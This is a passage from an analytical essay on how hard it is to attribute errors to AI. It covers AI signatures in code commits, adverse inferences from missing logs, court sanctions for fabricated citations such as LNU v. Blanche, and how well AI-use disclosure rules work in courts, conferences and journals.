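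Later studies have mostly measured other things, such as recalls and software updates, but they explain why the reports stay vague. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found no device codes specific to AI, and automated language tools proved too inaccurate, so the researchers screened entries by hand. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a coding scheme in which one top-level category covers problems with both ordinary software and AI. Some incidents are never reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that people may not connect an injury with a device or know how to report it. The FDA requires manufacturers to report, but reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports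 cannot provide a reliable rate of AI-related harm.

### Signatures in software

Software developers keep unusually good records. Most use Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. Some AI coding tools add their own name to the message or commit under their own account.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these signatures to trace security flaws back to AI. According to its description, the software takes a published flaw, finds the commit that fixed it, and then finds the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, a language model checks whether that commit introduced the flaw. This check is needed because the AI tool may only have reformatted a line that a person got wrong.

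By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 flaws to AI out of 46,831 published advisories. It could trace only the 24% of advisories, about 11,200, for which it had found a fix, and even among those, a commit without a signature may still be AI work. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Someone had removed most of the traces of AI, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times the 74 flaws confirmed at that point, or 370 to 740. The estimate rests on projects like OpenClaw, so it is little more than an informed guess.

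Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much a search for a single kind of signature misses. They searched a collection of more than 180 million code repositories and identified 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code up to October 2025. Searching only for the tool's own account found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In a December 2024 snapshot, they could not attribute any commits to the coding tool Cursor, although 28,909 projects contained its configuration file. The true number of AI commits is higher than the number they identified, by an unknown amount.

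Tools that sign their work will therefore look more dangerous than tools that do not. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the flaws the tracker finds, and in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* Zhao attributes this partly to their clearer signatures. If customers or courts used these counts to rank the tools, a company could improve its ranking by removing its tool's signature.

Signatures can also point to AI when a person did the work. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes for security flaws. The search linked 498 advisories to coding agents, but the researchers discarded 29 because a person's name had matched a tool's (Claude and Devin are names of both). Of the remaining 469, 448 had a commit that credited an agent directly. For the other 21, the only evidence was a settings or instruction file, which shows that a project was set up for an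 agent but not that the agent wrote the fix. The paper also notes that Git records are self-declared, so a developer can add or leave out a tool's name.

### When the record is missing

An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party that failed to keep or produce evidence it should have had. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), nobody could show how loud a ship worker's workplace had been, because the employer had not taken the noise measurements it should have. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain runs the risk of adverse findings.

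*Keefe* is the closer parallel for AI, because often nobody made a log. Suppose a hospital blames a nurse for a wrong dose, the nurse says the dosing software recommended it, and the hospital failed to keep logs that the law required. A court could accept the nurse's account on fairly thin evidence.

A missing log is stronger evidence that AI made an error when most organisations keep logs. Suppose the chance that AI made the error is 50% before anyone asks for the log. If 90% of organisations whose AI made such an error cannot produce a log, compared with 30% of those whose AI did not, the missing log raises the chance to 75%. If the figures are 90% and 80%, because hardly anyone keeps logs, it rises only to 53%. Where logs are rare, the best reason for an adverse inference is that nobody should gain by breaking a duty to keep them, and that reason applies only to those who had such a duty.

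American federal courts are stricter about when lost electronic records can count against a party. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost data were unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the loss was careless, the judge can do no more than is needed to repair the harm. The barrister in Ayinde deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, which would probably not count as intent under this rule. Some laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, also give injured people a right to demand records. Universities may ask students for drafts and version histories.

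A regulator can also penalise the missing record itself. NHTSA does this with daily fines for incomplete reports, which do not require anyone to guess what the missing data would have shown.

### What records cost, and who can afford them

Text is cheap to store. If 50 lawyers each exchange 20,000 words a day with a chatbot, the firm produces about 1.5 gigabytes of plain text in a year. Vehicle data take up more space, especially camera images. CLEPA, the trade association of Europe's car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that keeping too much data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Its members would bear some of those costs, so it has reason to stress them, but it objects only to keeping data that are not essential.

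Privacy is usually the more serious problem. A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a log creates a second copy that someone could steal or demand in court. Germany's position data show where a driver has been. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes a compromise in which the car's display shows when the automated feature was switched on or off, but data-protection limits apply to the exact times. This protects drivers but restricts access to the information a crash victim most needs.

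Access can also vary from country to country. OICA, the carmakers' international association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation No. 157 had no common rules for retrieving the data and that some countries wanted extra items such as location. A UN working party agreed in the same year that the data could be used in liability cases but that this was not the recorder's main purpose, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle rules.

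A logging duty makes most sense for an organisation that chooses the AI tool, controls its logs and profits from its use. The AI Act broadly follows this approach, limiting the duty to logs under the organisation's control and exempting people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A student using a free chatbot has no logging system and may not realise that a conversation will matter months later, so a missing log should count very little against them. A lawyer who works alone falls in between, and could reasonably be expected to save any chat that supplied a citation, but not to prove that no other chat took place.

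## Making the signer answer, whatever the source of the error

A lawyer who kept no drafts or chat logs may be unable to show where a false citation came from, but the court still knows who signed the brief. If the rule applies regardless of an error's origin, the signature is enough to hold the lawyer responsible. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied such a rule in *LNU v. Blanche* to two lawyers who had blamed invented cases on typing errors. Most of their punishment, though, was for misleading the judges about where the cases came from, and the origin does matter for that breach.

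### Two cases that never existed

The lawyers' clients were seeking asylum in the United States. Mike Sethi, who appears to run the California firm that represented them, signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The brief also attributed quotations to two real judgments that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not raise these errors. Sethi's colleague William Rounds came across the two false cases while preparing for the hearing and told Sethi.

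Sethi then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The names are similar, but the volume and page numbers differ, as does the year of *Lai*. Neither real case supported the argument. The brief had cited "Lay" for a point about affidavits, which *Lai* does not mention, so Sethi also asked to change the word "affidavits" to "corroboration".

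At the hearing, Rounds said it looked like a copy-and-paste error. He denied three times that anyone had used AI, and conceded only under further questioning that it was "possible". He then explained that Sethi had only reviewed the brief. An unlicensed law graduate had drafted it, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

The judges ordered both men to explain why they should not face sanctions, suspension or disbarment. By then the judges had also found nonexistent cases, "Eduardo" again among them, in Sethi's briefs for two other clients. The lawyers replied that they had not suspected AI because their firm prohibited it and told its drafters to check every citation. They now accepted that a drafter's unauthorised use of AI was "more likely than not" the cause. The order mentions no statement from the drafter and no record of the drafting, so the origin was never established more firmly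 than that. The errors did not harm the clients, because the court had already granted their petition.

### What a signature promises

Federal appeal rules require a brief to cite legal authorities for its arguments and a lawyer to sign it. According to an advisory committee note to the Ninth Circuit's rules, a lawyer who signs a filing states that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy. The judges concluded that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not during research or drafting. It generally does not matter whether a false case came from an AI tool or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence".

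Sethi could not avoid responsibility by saying that he did not know his staff had used AI, that other real cases supported the same points, or that the points were minor. By signing, he was stating that he had checked the authorities himself. Both lawyers had admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" from their drafters, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

This comes close to strict liability for serious errors. The judges said that not every minor typing error breaks the rules, and they left open how they would treat a quotation that ended up beside the wrong case because someone had rearranged the sentences. So a court still has to decide whether an error is a slip that careful people make. It can usually do this by comparing the citation with the nearest real case, without finding out whether a chatbot was involved.

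The duty of candour forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court. A lawyer who discovers a hallucinated citation in a filed brief must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the kind of error and disclose how it happened. Quietly substituting a real case is not enough, because the signed brief has already asserted that the false one exists. Sethi made such a substitution in another client's case after the judges had ordered him to explain himself. His notice called the invented cases "errors" and listed replacements.

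For cases where a lawyer does not know how an error came about, the judges wrote that "Candor requires admissions of uncertainty". Rounds could have met the duty by saying that he had not drafted the brief or read the cases, and did not know whether the drafter had used AI. A lawyer can therefore be candid about an error even when its origin is undetermined.

### How the judges inferred what the lawyers knew

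California's professional rules, which the court applied, require actual knowledge that a statement is false, but they allow a judge to infer that knowledge from the circumstances. The judges could find no plausible way for typing errors to have turned the two real citations into the false ones, and the proposed replacements did not support the brief. The judges inferred that the lawyers had looked for the closest real names to hide the source of the false citations, and had known from the start that these were not typing errors.

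That inference seems a little too strong. Lawyers who don't read the cases in their own briefs might also propose replacements without reading them, and believe that a case with a similar name was the one they meant. The judges partly acknowledge this by describing the false statements as made "knowingly or recklessly", although the California rule covers only knowing ones. Both lawyers gave up their right to an evidentiary hearing, so nobody cross-examined them on their account.

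The reasoning about the denial of AI is much stronger. Within minutes, Rounds went from flatly denying that anyone had used AI to calling it "possible". Even if he did not yet know that the drafter had used AI, the judges found it "beyond belief" that he knew the drafter had not. He misrepresented his own certainty. If the drafter had invented both cases without AI, his denial would have been true, but he would still have claimed knowledge he did not have. A court can make this finding without knowing where the error came from.

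The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judge in every pending case, and the judges had it sent to the California bar. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury in each filing whether anyone used AI, name any tool used, and certify that the signer has reviewed the filing and that its citations are real. The judges explained that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief, and that the severity was "owed to this repeated failure of candor".

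### The same penalty with different findings about AI

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit found by elimination that a lawyer had used AI. The opinion (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief signed by the lawyer, Heather Hersh. She said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and when pressed she named six sources. One of them, Google Scholar, has no case summaries that could have misled her. The judges read the summaries on three other free sites and found none of the false quotations. The remaining two sources were generative AI products.

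Hersh eventually admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her, and found that AI had drafted a substantial part of the brief, if not all of it. The elimination is good evidence that AI supplied the quotations, but weaker evidence that it wrote most of the brief, since a lawyer can paste twenty false quotations into an argument she wrote herself. The judges fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the fine would probably have been lower if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

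Judge Gabriel Gorenstein used a similar method in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, according to Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*. The lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, blamed typing errors, secondary sources and the limits of legal databases, but did not show how any of them could have produced a nonexistent case. Gorenstein thought that either a person had deliberately invented the citations or an AI system had generated them. Lindsay had sworn that nobody helped her, so he found that she had used AI.

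The English judges in *Ayinde* faced the same two possibilities, AI or deliberate invention, and did not choose between them. Lindsay's statement ruled out a dishonest assistant, but she could still have invented the cases herself. Attributing them to AI was arguably kinder to her, because deliberate invention would have been worse. Her fine was also $2,500. Gorenstein explained it by citing her refusal to say how the citations got into her briefs and the false citations she had filed in two further documents after his first order.

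In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the founder of MyPillow, the lawyer Christopher Kachouroff admitted using AI only when the judge asked him directly, and then admitted that he had not checked the citations, according to Reason's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in Defense Filing in Coomer v. Lindell*. The penalty did not depend on his admission of AI use. Lawyers may use AI in court work, as NPR (2025) explained, but the judge found that Kachouroff and his co-counsel had broken the rule requiring them to certify that their claims have a basis in law.

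The heaviest fines came in a case where the judges made no finding about AI. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) describes more than two dozen false citations and misstatements in appeals over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit asked the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. They refused to answer, arguing among other things that the court's order was void because a clerk had signed it.

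The Sixth Circuit judges did not need to know whether AI made the errors. One appeal rule let them award costs and legal fees for a frivolous appeal, even if the lawyers had not meant it to be frivolous. Fines required a finding of bad faith. The judges based theirs partly on the lawyers' failure to explain themselves and partly on the view that any reasonable lawyer should know a case is meritless when its only support is imaginary. They fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

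| Case | What the court established about AI | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | The lawyer admitted using it | $3,000 for each of two lawyers |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | AI drafted much or all of the brief, found by elimination | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Nothing | $15,000 each, opponents' fees, double costs |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | AI generated the citations, found by elimination | $2,500 |
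| *LNU v. Blanche* | The lawyers conceded that AI was the probable cause | $2,500 each, six months' suspension |

Five cases are too few to show how courts generally set penalties, and the lawyers in *Whiting* were unusually defiant. But in all five, the court could punish the filing without knowing where the errors came from. Judges who did investigate the source used the answer mainly to decide whether the lawyer had been honest afterwards.

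### What a count of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected decisions about hallucinated material since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts his total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. That is more than three times the 712 reported eleven months earlier in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

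The total includes errors that were not proven to come from AI. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes decisions in which a court discussed AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. One entry concerns a single cited case that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyers could find, and the judge left open whether the citation was a typing error.

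Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the file on 12 October. Of 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so about four-fifths did not name the tool. Many entries are warnings. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and the median among the 158 that listed a sum of money was $3,000.

The collection also leaves out false citations that no judge connected with AI. This is sensible for a list of hallucinations, but it makes the list a poor guide to how often courts enforce the origin-neutral rule. If a judge followed the rule and fined a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case without mentioning AI, Charlotin would not include the decision. American cases are also over-represented because American court records are easier to search. Nobody knows how many briefs contained false citations that went unnoticed,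 as nearly happened in *LNU*.

The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, but part of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. If these figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so he would have added more than 200 older decisions since then.

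In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. People without lawyers account for 64% of his entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%.

### Papers and official reports

Academic conferences can apply the same rule. ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers for false references, whether or not software had produced them. Its organisers only had to show that the references were false, whereas the ICML organisers had to prove that reviewers had used a language model.

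Conferences still have to decide what counts as a false citation. A strict check would punish authors misled by a website's faulty "cite" button, like those in Xu and colleagues' audit. Gorenstein avoided this problem in *Jimenez-Fogarty* by ignoring citations with a wrong page number or name and counting only cases that nobody could find or that had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. A conference could do the same. But rejecting a paper would also punish its co-authors, as it did at ICML, whereas a judge can fine just the lawyer who signed.

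Official reports often have no equivalent of a signature. In May 2025, the White House published a report on children's health that cited several studies that do not exist. The press secretary blamed formatting, and officials replaced the false references without explaining how they got there. The report came from a commission, so readers could not hold any individual to a promise of accuracy.

A contract can make the signer responsible for errors, whatever their source. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report containing nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model, but did not say that the model had caused the errors. The government did not need to prove that the model had caused them, because it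 had paid for an accurate report.

Government lawyers sign what they file, and the same rule can reach them. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to military health cover complained that a federal prosecutor's response contained fabricated quotations, and the judge agreed. Charlotin lists an Israeli case in which the prosecution, trying to keep a seized phone, cited a law that does not exist. The judge called it a disgrace but imposed no sanction.

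### Whom the rule protects

Unlike a penalty based on a detector's score, the origin-neutral rule cannot punish someone merely for writing like a machine. A lawyer who cites real cases accurately has nothing to answer for, even if the prose is formulaic. Filing an invented case is still a fault when no AI was used, because the lawyer should have checked it. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools*, counsel said her nonexistent cases were "placeholder references" left over from early drafts. If so, AI may have had no part in them, but the court and the other side still had to search for them.

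The rule also works when an investigation fails. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge found that two cases cited in an eviction brief were not real, and the court never established how the brief was prepared, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another "Filing That Cited Fake Court Cases"* (2023). Six legal experts suspected AI, but the judge could hold a sanctions hearing without settling whether they were right.

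Somebody still has to notice the error. A search will expose a nonexistent case, but a real case that does not support the point is harder to catch. The Ninth Circuit judges suspect that such inaccuracies may be more dangerous in the long run, because finding them requires close reading and some are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those tools date from 2024, so current ones may do better. As invented cases become rarer, courts will probably argue less about where an error came from and more about whether there was one.

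### Signers who cannot check

A practising lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but people who represent themselves may not have access to the databases or know how to read what they find. They make up 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. The rule applies to them too, though judges often respond to their errors with a warning.

Charlotin describes a landlord in Quebec who used ChatGPT to translate the province's civil code and relied on the result to try to repossess a home. The translation had a completely different meaning from the original. The tribunal refused the repossession because he had misread the law, but it accepted that he was sincere and rejected the tenant's claim of abuse. He could hardly have checked the translation, because he did not know the language well enough to read the original.

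If such people are excused, someone else must check their work. In another case on the list, from British Columbia, a woman without a lawyer cited four decisions that do not exist. The other side was a small company whose owner struggled to understand her submissions and wasted time researching them. The tribunal accepted that she had not knowingly cited false cases, but found her reckless and ordered her to pay the company 500 Canadian dollars. This seems a fair compromise, because compensating the other side for wasted time is easier to justify than a punitive fine when the signer did not know better.

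The signer is not always the only careless contributor. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers used three AI tools to outline a brief, and colleagues at two firms put false citations from the outline into the filed version without checking them. The judge-appointed official who heard the dispute ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 together and spared the individual lawyers because they had been candid. In California, a magistrate judge fined a lawyer primarily for failing to supervise a colleague whose filings contained invented cases (Bloomberg Government, *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*, 2026). Courts can therefore hold the people who organise the work responsible as well as the signer, without tracing each false citation to its source.

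The rule does not extend to the company that made the tool. Lawyers in *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* told the court that LexisNexis had marketed its AI product as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". That may be a good reason to complain to LexisNexis, but it does not excuse the lawyers from a rule that required them to check. If every signer checked, the errors would rarely reach a court, and the toolmaker would have less reason to prevent them. Checking takes time, and the rule leaves that work to users, even when the company could reduce the errors with less effort. A signer who wants the maker to pay must still show that the tool caused the error.

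### When a denial looks like a lie

The duty of candour is the part of this system most likely to wrong an honest person. Once judges have seen hundreds of lawyers deny AI use and then admit it, a denial starts to look like evidence of guilt. But even when AI probably produced a citation, the lawyer who denies using it may not be lying. Suppose 100 lawyers file invented cases and all deny using AI. AI produced the citation in 90 cases, but in 30 of those a junior or a search engine supplied it and the lawyer did not know it came from AI. A judge who treats every denial as a lie would be right about 60 lawyers and wrong about 40.

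The 30 in this example are invented, but people can use AI without noticing. In November 2026, a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes The Guardian's understanding that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The barrister in *Ayinde* eventually offered a similar explanation, without evidence. In Trinidad, a lawyer denied using AI and said a junior research assistant had found the false cases through Google and Google Scholar. The judge thought the citations had the pattern of AI output and referred the matter to a disciplinary committee. The assistant may well have described the search accurately and still copied the cases from an AI answer.

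Not mentioning AI is risky too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *As Colossal a Collection of Excuses and Projection* reports a Florida case, *The Doc App v. Leafwell*, in which a lawyer blamed "clerical" errors and did not mention AI in his response to the court. He had told his opponent by email that he used AI for drafting but checked every authority. The judge treated reckless AI use as the likely explanation, partly because the lawyer's excuses made no sense. The judge ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees, referred him to the Florida bar and required him to attach the order to future cases in the district. The lawyer accepted that he deserved some sanction, but objected that the court's original order had never asked him about AI, so he had no notice that it would count against him. That seems a reasonable complaint, because a court should ask about AI before drawing a conclusion from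 a lawyer's silence about it.

If lawyers who admit using AI and apologise receive lighter penalties, a lawyer who does not know where an error came from has a reason to blame AI. That explanation is embarrassing, but safer than admitting that somebody in the office invented a case. The concession in *LNU* came from two lawyers who had not drafted the brief and were facing possible disbarment, so it is only modest evidence of what the drafter did. Researchers who count such admissions as confirmed AI errors may overstate AI's share of errors.

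Judges can reduce both dangers by asking how a brief was prepared rather than whether AI wrote it. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit asked for a copy of every cited authority, the name of whoever wrote each brief and an account of how the lawyers had checked the citations. It also asked whether they had used AI. A lawyer who does not know where a false case came from can still answer the other questions truthfully.

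## What disclosure duties achieve when no one can check them

Judges usually don't ask how someone prepared a document until a reader has found an error in it. A disclosure duty requires authors to declare their use of AI earlier, when they file or submit the work. Usually nobody can check the declaration, because the evidence that would show whether AI made an error is missing here too. Such a duty has some useful effects, but when the chance of being caught is small, those who comply are mostly people who would have been honest anyway.

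### Four kinds of duty

The broadest duty covers any use of AI. In the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas, *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. Anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it came from such a tool. The Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, signed in April 2025, requires a certificate with every filing, stating which AI tool the party used and how. A standing order of the Northern District of Georgia (2025) covers AI used "in any capacity" and requires filers to certify under penalty of perjury that they have reviewed the document themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, an online tracker, lists 224 entries tagged as requiring disclosure,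 verification or both, and only six tagged as prohibiting AI.

Other rules focus on substantial use. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference ICLR told authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and warned that breaking its rules could lead to desk rejection, meaning rejection without peer review. In November 2025, it announced that it would desk-reject papers that hid extensive use, as well as papers with false claims or hallucinated references. ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with tasks such as hypotheses, proofs, synthetic data and translation, but only recommends disclosure for editing code, drafting text and formatting references.

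A third kind of rule requires a certificate that someone checked the AI's work. In Texas, the Denton County District Courts' *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires certification that a human verified all AI-generated material in "traditional (non-AI) legal sources". In New South Wales, an author who uses AI for written submissions must verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

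Finally, a court can wait until it has a reason to ask. Under the duty of candour in *LNU v. Blanche*, lawyers must explain a false citation once they discover it. Singapore does not require disclosure in advance, but its courts may ask about AI use and have people declare that they followed the guidelines, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. In England, professional rules already forbid barristers and solicitors to mislead the court, and citing a fictitious case misleads it whether or not AI made the case up.

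### Courts that declined

In late 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) reproduces the wording. More than a dozen lawyers objected that the rule was unnecessary or ambiguous, or would discourage useful work with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, complained that the rule treated all uses alike, since a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to draft a whole motion would make the same declaration as one who has written the motion and pastes in a single troublesome section.

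The Fifth Circuit's judges dropped the proposal in June 2024. In their notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, they reminded lawyers that existing rules require them to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. The Northern District of Texas, whose appeals go to the Fifth Circuit, adopted its own disclosure rule the day the notice appeared. A lawyer in Dallas therefore has to declare AI use in the trial court but not on appeal.

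England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, reached a similar conclusion after a longer inquiry. Its working group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), gives three reasons against a general requirement that lawyers declare AI use in written arguments. AI is becoming so embedded in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. A rule would also have to define which uses count, and a declaration could raise further questions for the court and cause delay. The working group thought it enough that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for the document. The final report, published in October 2026, kept this position and also rejected a general duty to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

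The Council did recommend declarations for evidence. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports. Experts would have to explain such use in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Treating evidence differently from legal argument is sensible. A legal argument depends on its reasoning and sources, which the other side can examine. A witness statement is valuable because it records what the witness remembers in their own words, so a polished version can mislead even if no sentence in it is false.

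### When hiding pays

An author who has used AI and cares only about the outcome will disclose it if the expected penalty for hiding is larger than the cost of admitting it. Let *q* be the chance of being caught, *S* the sanction and *D* the cost of admitting use. Disclosure then pays only if

*qS* > *D*

Suppose a conference paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and admitting AI use would lower that to 28%. If the organisers discover hidden use, they reject the paper. Disclosing improves the author's chances only if the chance of being caught is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the paper has a 29.7% chance of acceptance when the author hides AI use and a 28% chance when the author admits it.

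An author who hides AI use is unlikely to be caught, because someone has to notice an error and then show that AI was used. Suppose 5% of AI-assisted papers contain an invented reference, reviewers notice half of those, and the organisers can establish AI use in 40% of those cases. The chance of being caught is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%, and an author who checks every reference can bring it close to zero. The sanction for hiding AI therefore falls mainly on people whose work also contains an error, and an origin-neutral rule could punish them for the error alone.

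Most people also dislike signing a false statement. If *H* is the weight a person gives to that, the condition becomes *qS* + *H* > *D*, and when *q* is tiny the decision depends almost entirely on *H*. Take 1,000 authors who used AI, of whom 300 would never lie about it and 700 consider only the outcome. At a 1% chance of being caught, the 300 disclose and lose about six acceptances in total. The 700 hide their AI use, and the organisers catch about seven of them, who lose about two acceptances in total. The 300 honest authors therefore bear roughly three-quarters of the total loss.

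Organisers can change this in three ways. They can raise the chance of being caught, as ICML did with its hidden phrases, which let Agarwal and colleagues enforce a promise that nobody could otherwise have checked. They can raise the sanction, but at a 1% chance of being caught it would have to equal the loss of nearly seven such papers, and a sanction that heavy does great harm whenever the organisers accuse the wrong person. Or they can reduce the penalty for disclosure. In the example, disclosing would be the better choice if the penalty were less than 0.3 points, even if detection did not improve.

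*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists similar considerations, including how easily readers can detect AI, the penalty for a false claim and the stigma writers expect. Fang and Lee add that writers may disclose because others do or because they hope to look honest. Their list draws on earlier research, and they had not yet measured how the factors combine.

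### How much authors declare

Scientific journals provide something close to a test of disclosure duties that nobody enforces. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could read, 76 (about 0.1%) declared AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but their statistical estimate of AI use was about 40 times as high.

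The ratio of 40 to 1 probably overstates rule-breaking. He and Bu counted disclosure statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references. Some journals had no policy to break, and the estimate does not distinguish light polishing from drafting. Still, there is little sign that the policies had much effect. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without them. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI were in journals with a policy, about the share expected if policies did not affect disclosure and papers were spread proportionally across journals.

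Authors disclose AI use more often when a publisher gives them a place to do it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched 1.8 million engineering articles and found disclosure statements in 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Most were in Elsevier articles, which the paper attributes to the publisher's request for a separate declaration. The search missed unusually worded statements, so the true share is higher.

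Disclosure rates are far higher at conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. This may be partly because ICLR asked for a separate section and EMNLP offered a checklist. Computer scientists may also be less embarrassed about AI than other researchers. Nobody knows how many of the authors who disclosed nothing used AI, so these figures do not show how many broke the rule.

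Many of the statements give readers little information. One appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, and Pangram flagged it as AI-generated. About 97% of ICLR's disclosures mentioned editing the paper's text, while 2% mentioned synthetic data. The 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought disclosure was most necessary for synthetic data. Editing is certainly more common, but authors may also be disclosing harmless uses and leaving out serious ones, and readers cannot tell whether they are.

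A signed denial is not much more reliable. At the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle signed a statement denying AI use but submitted at least one essay that GPTZero flagged. The programme did not run submissions through a detector, so applicants who signed falsely were unlikely to be caught.

### What admitting AI use costs

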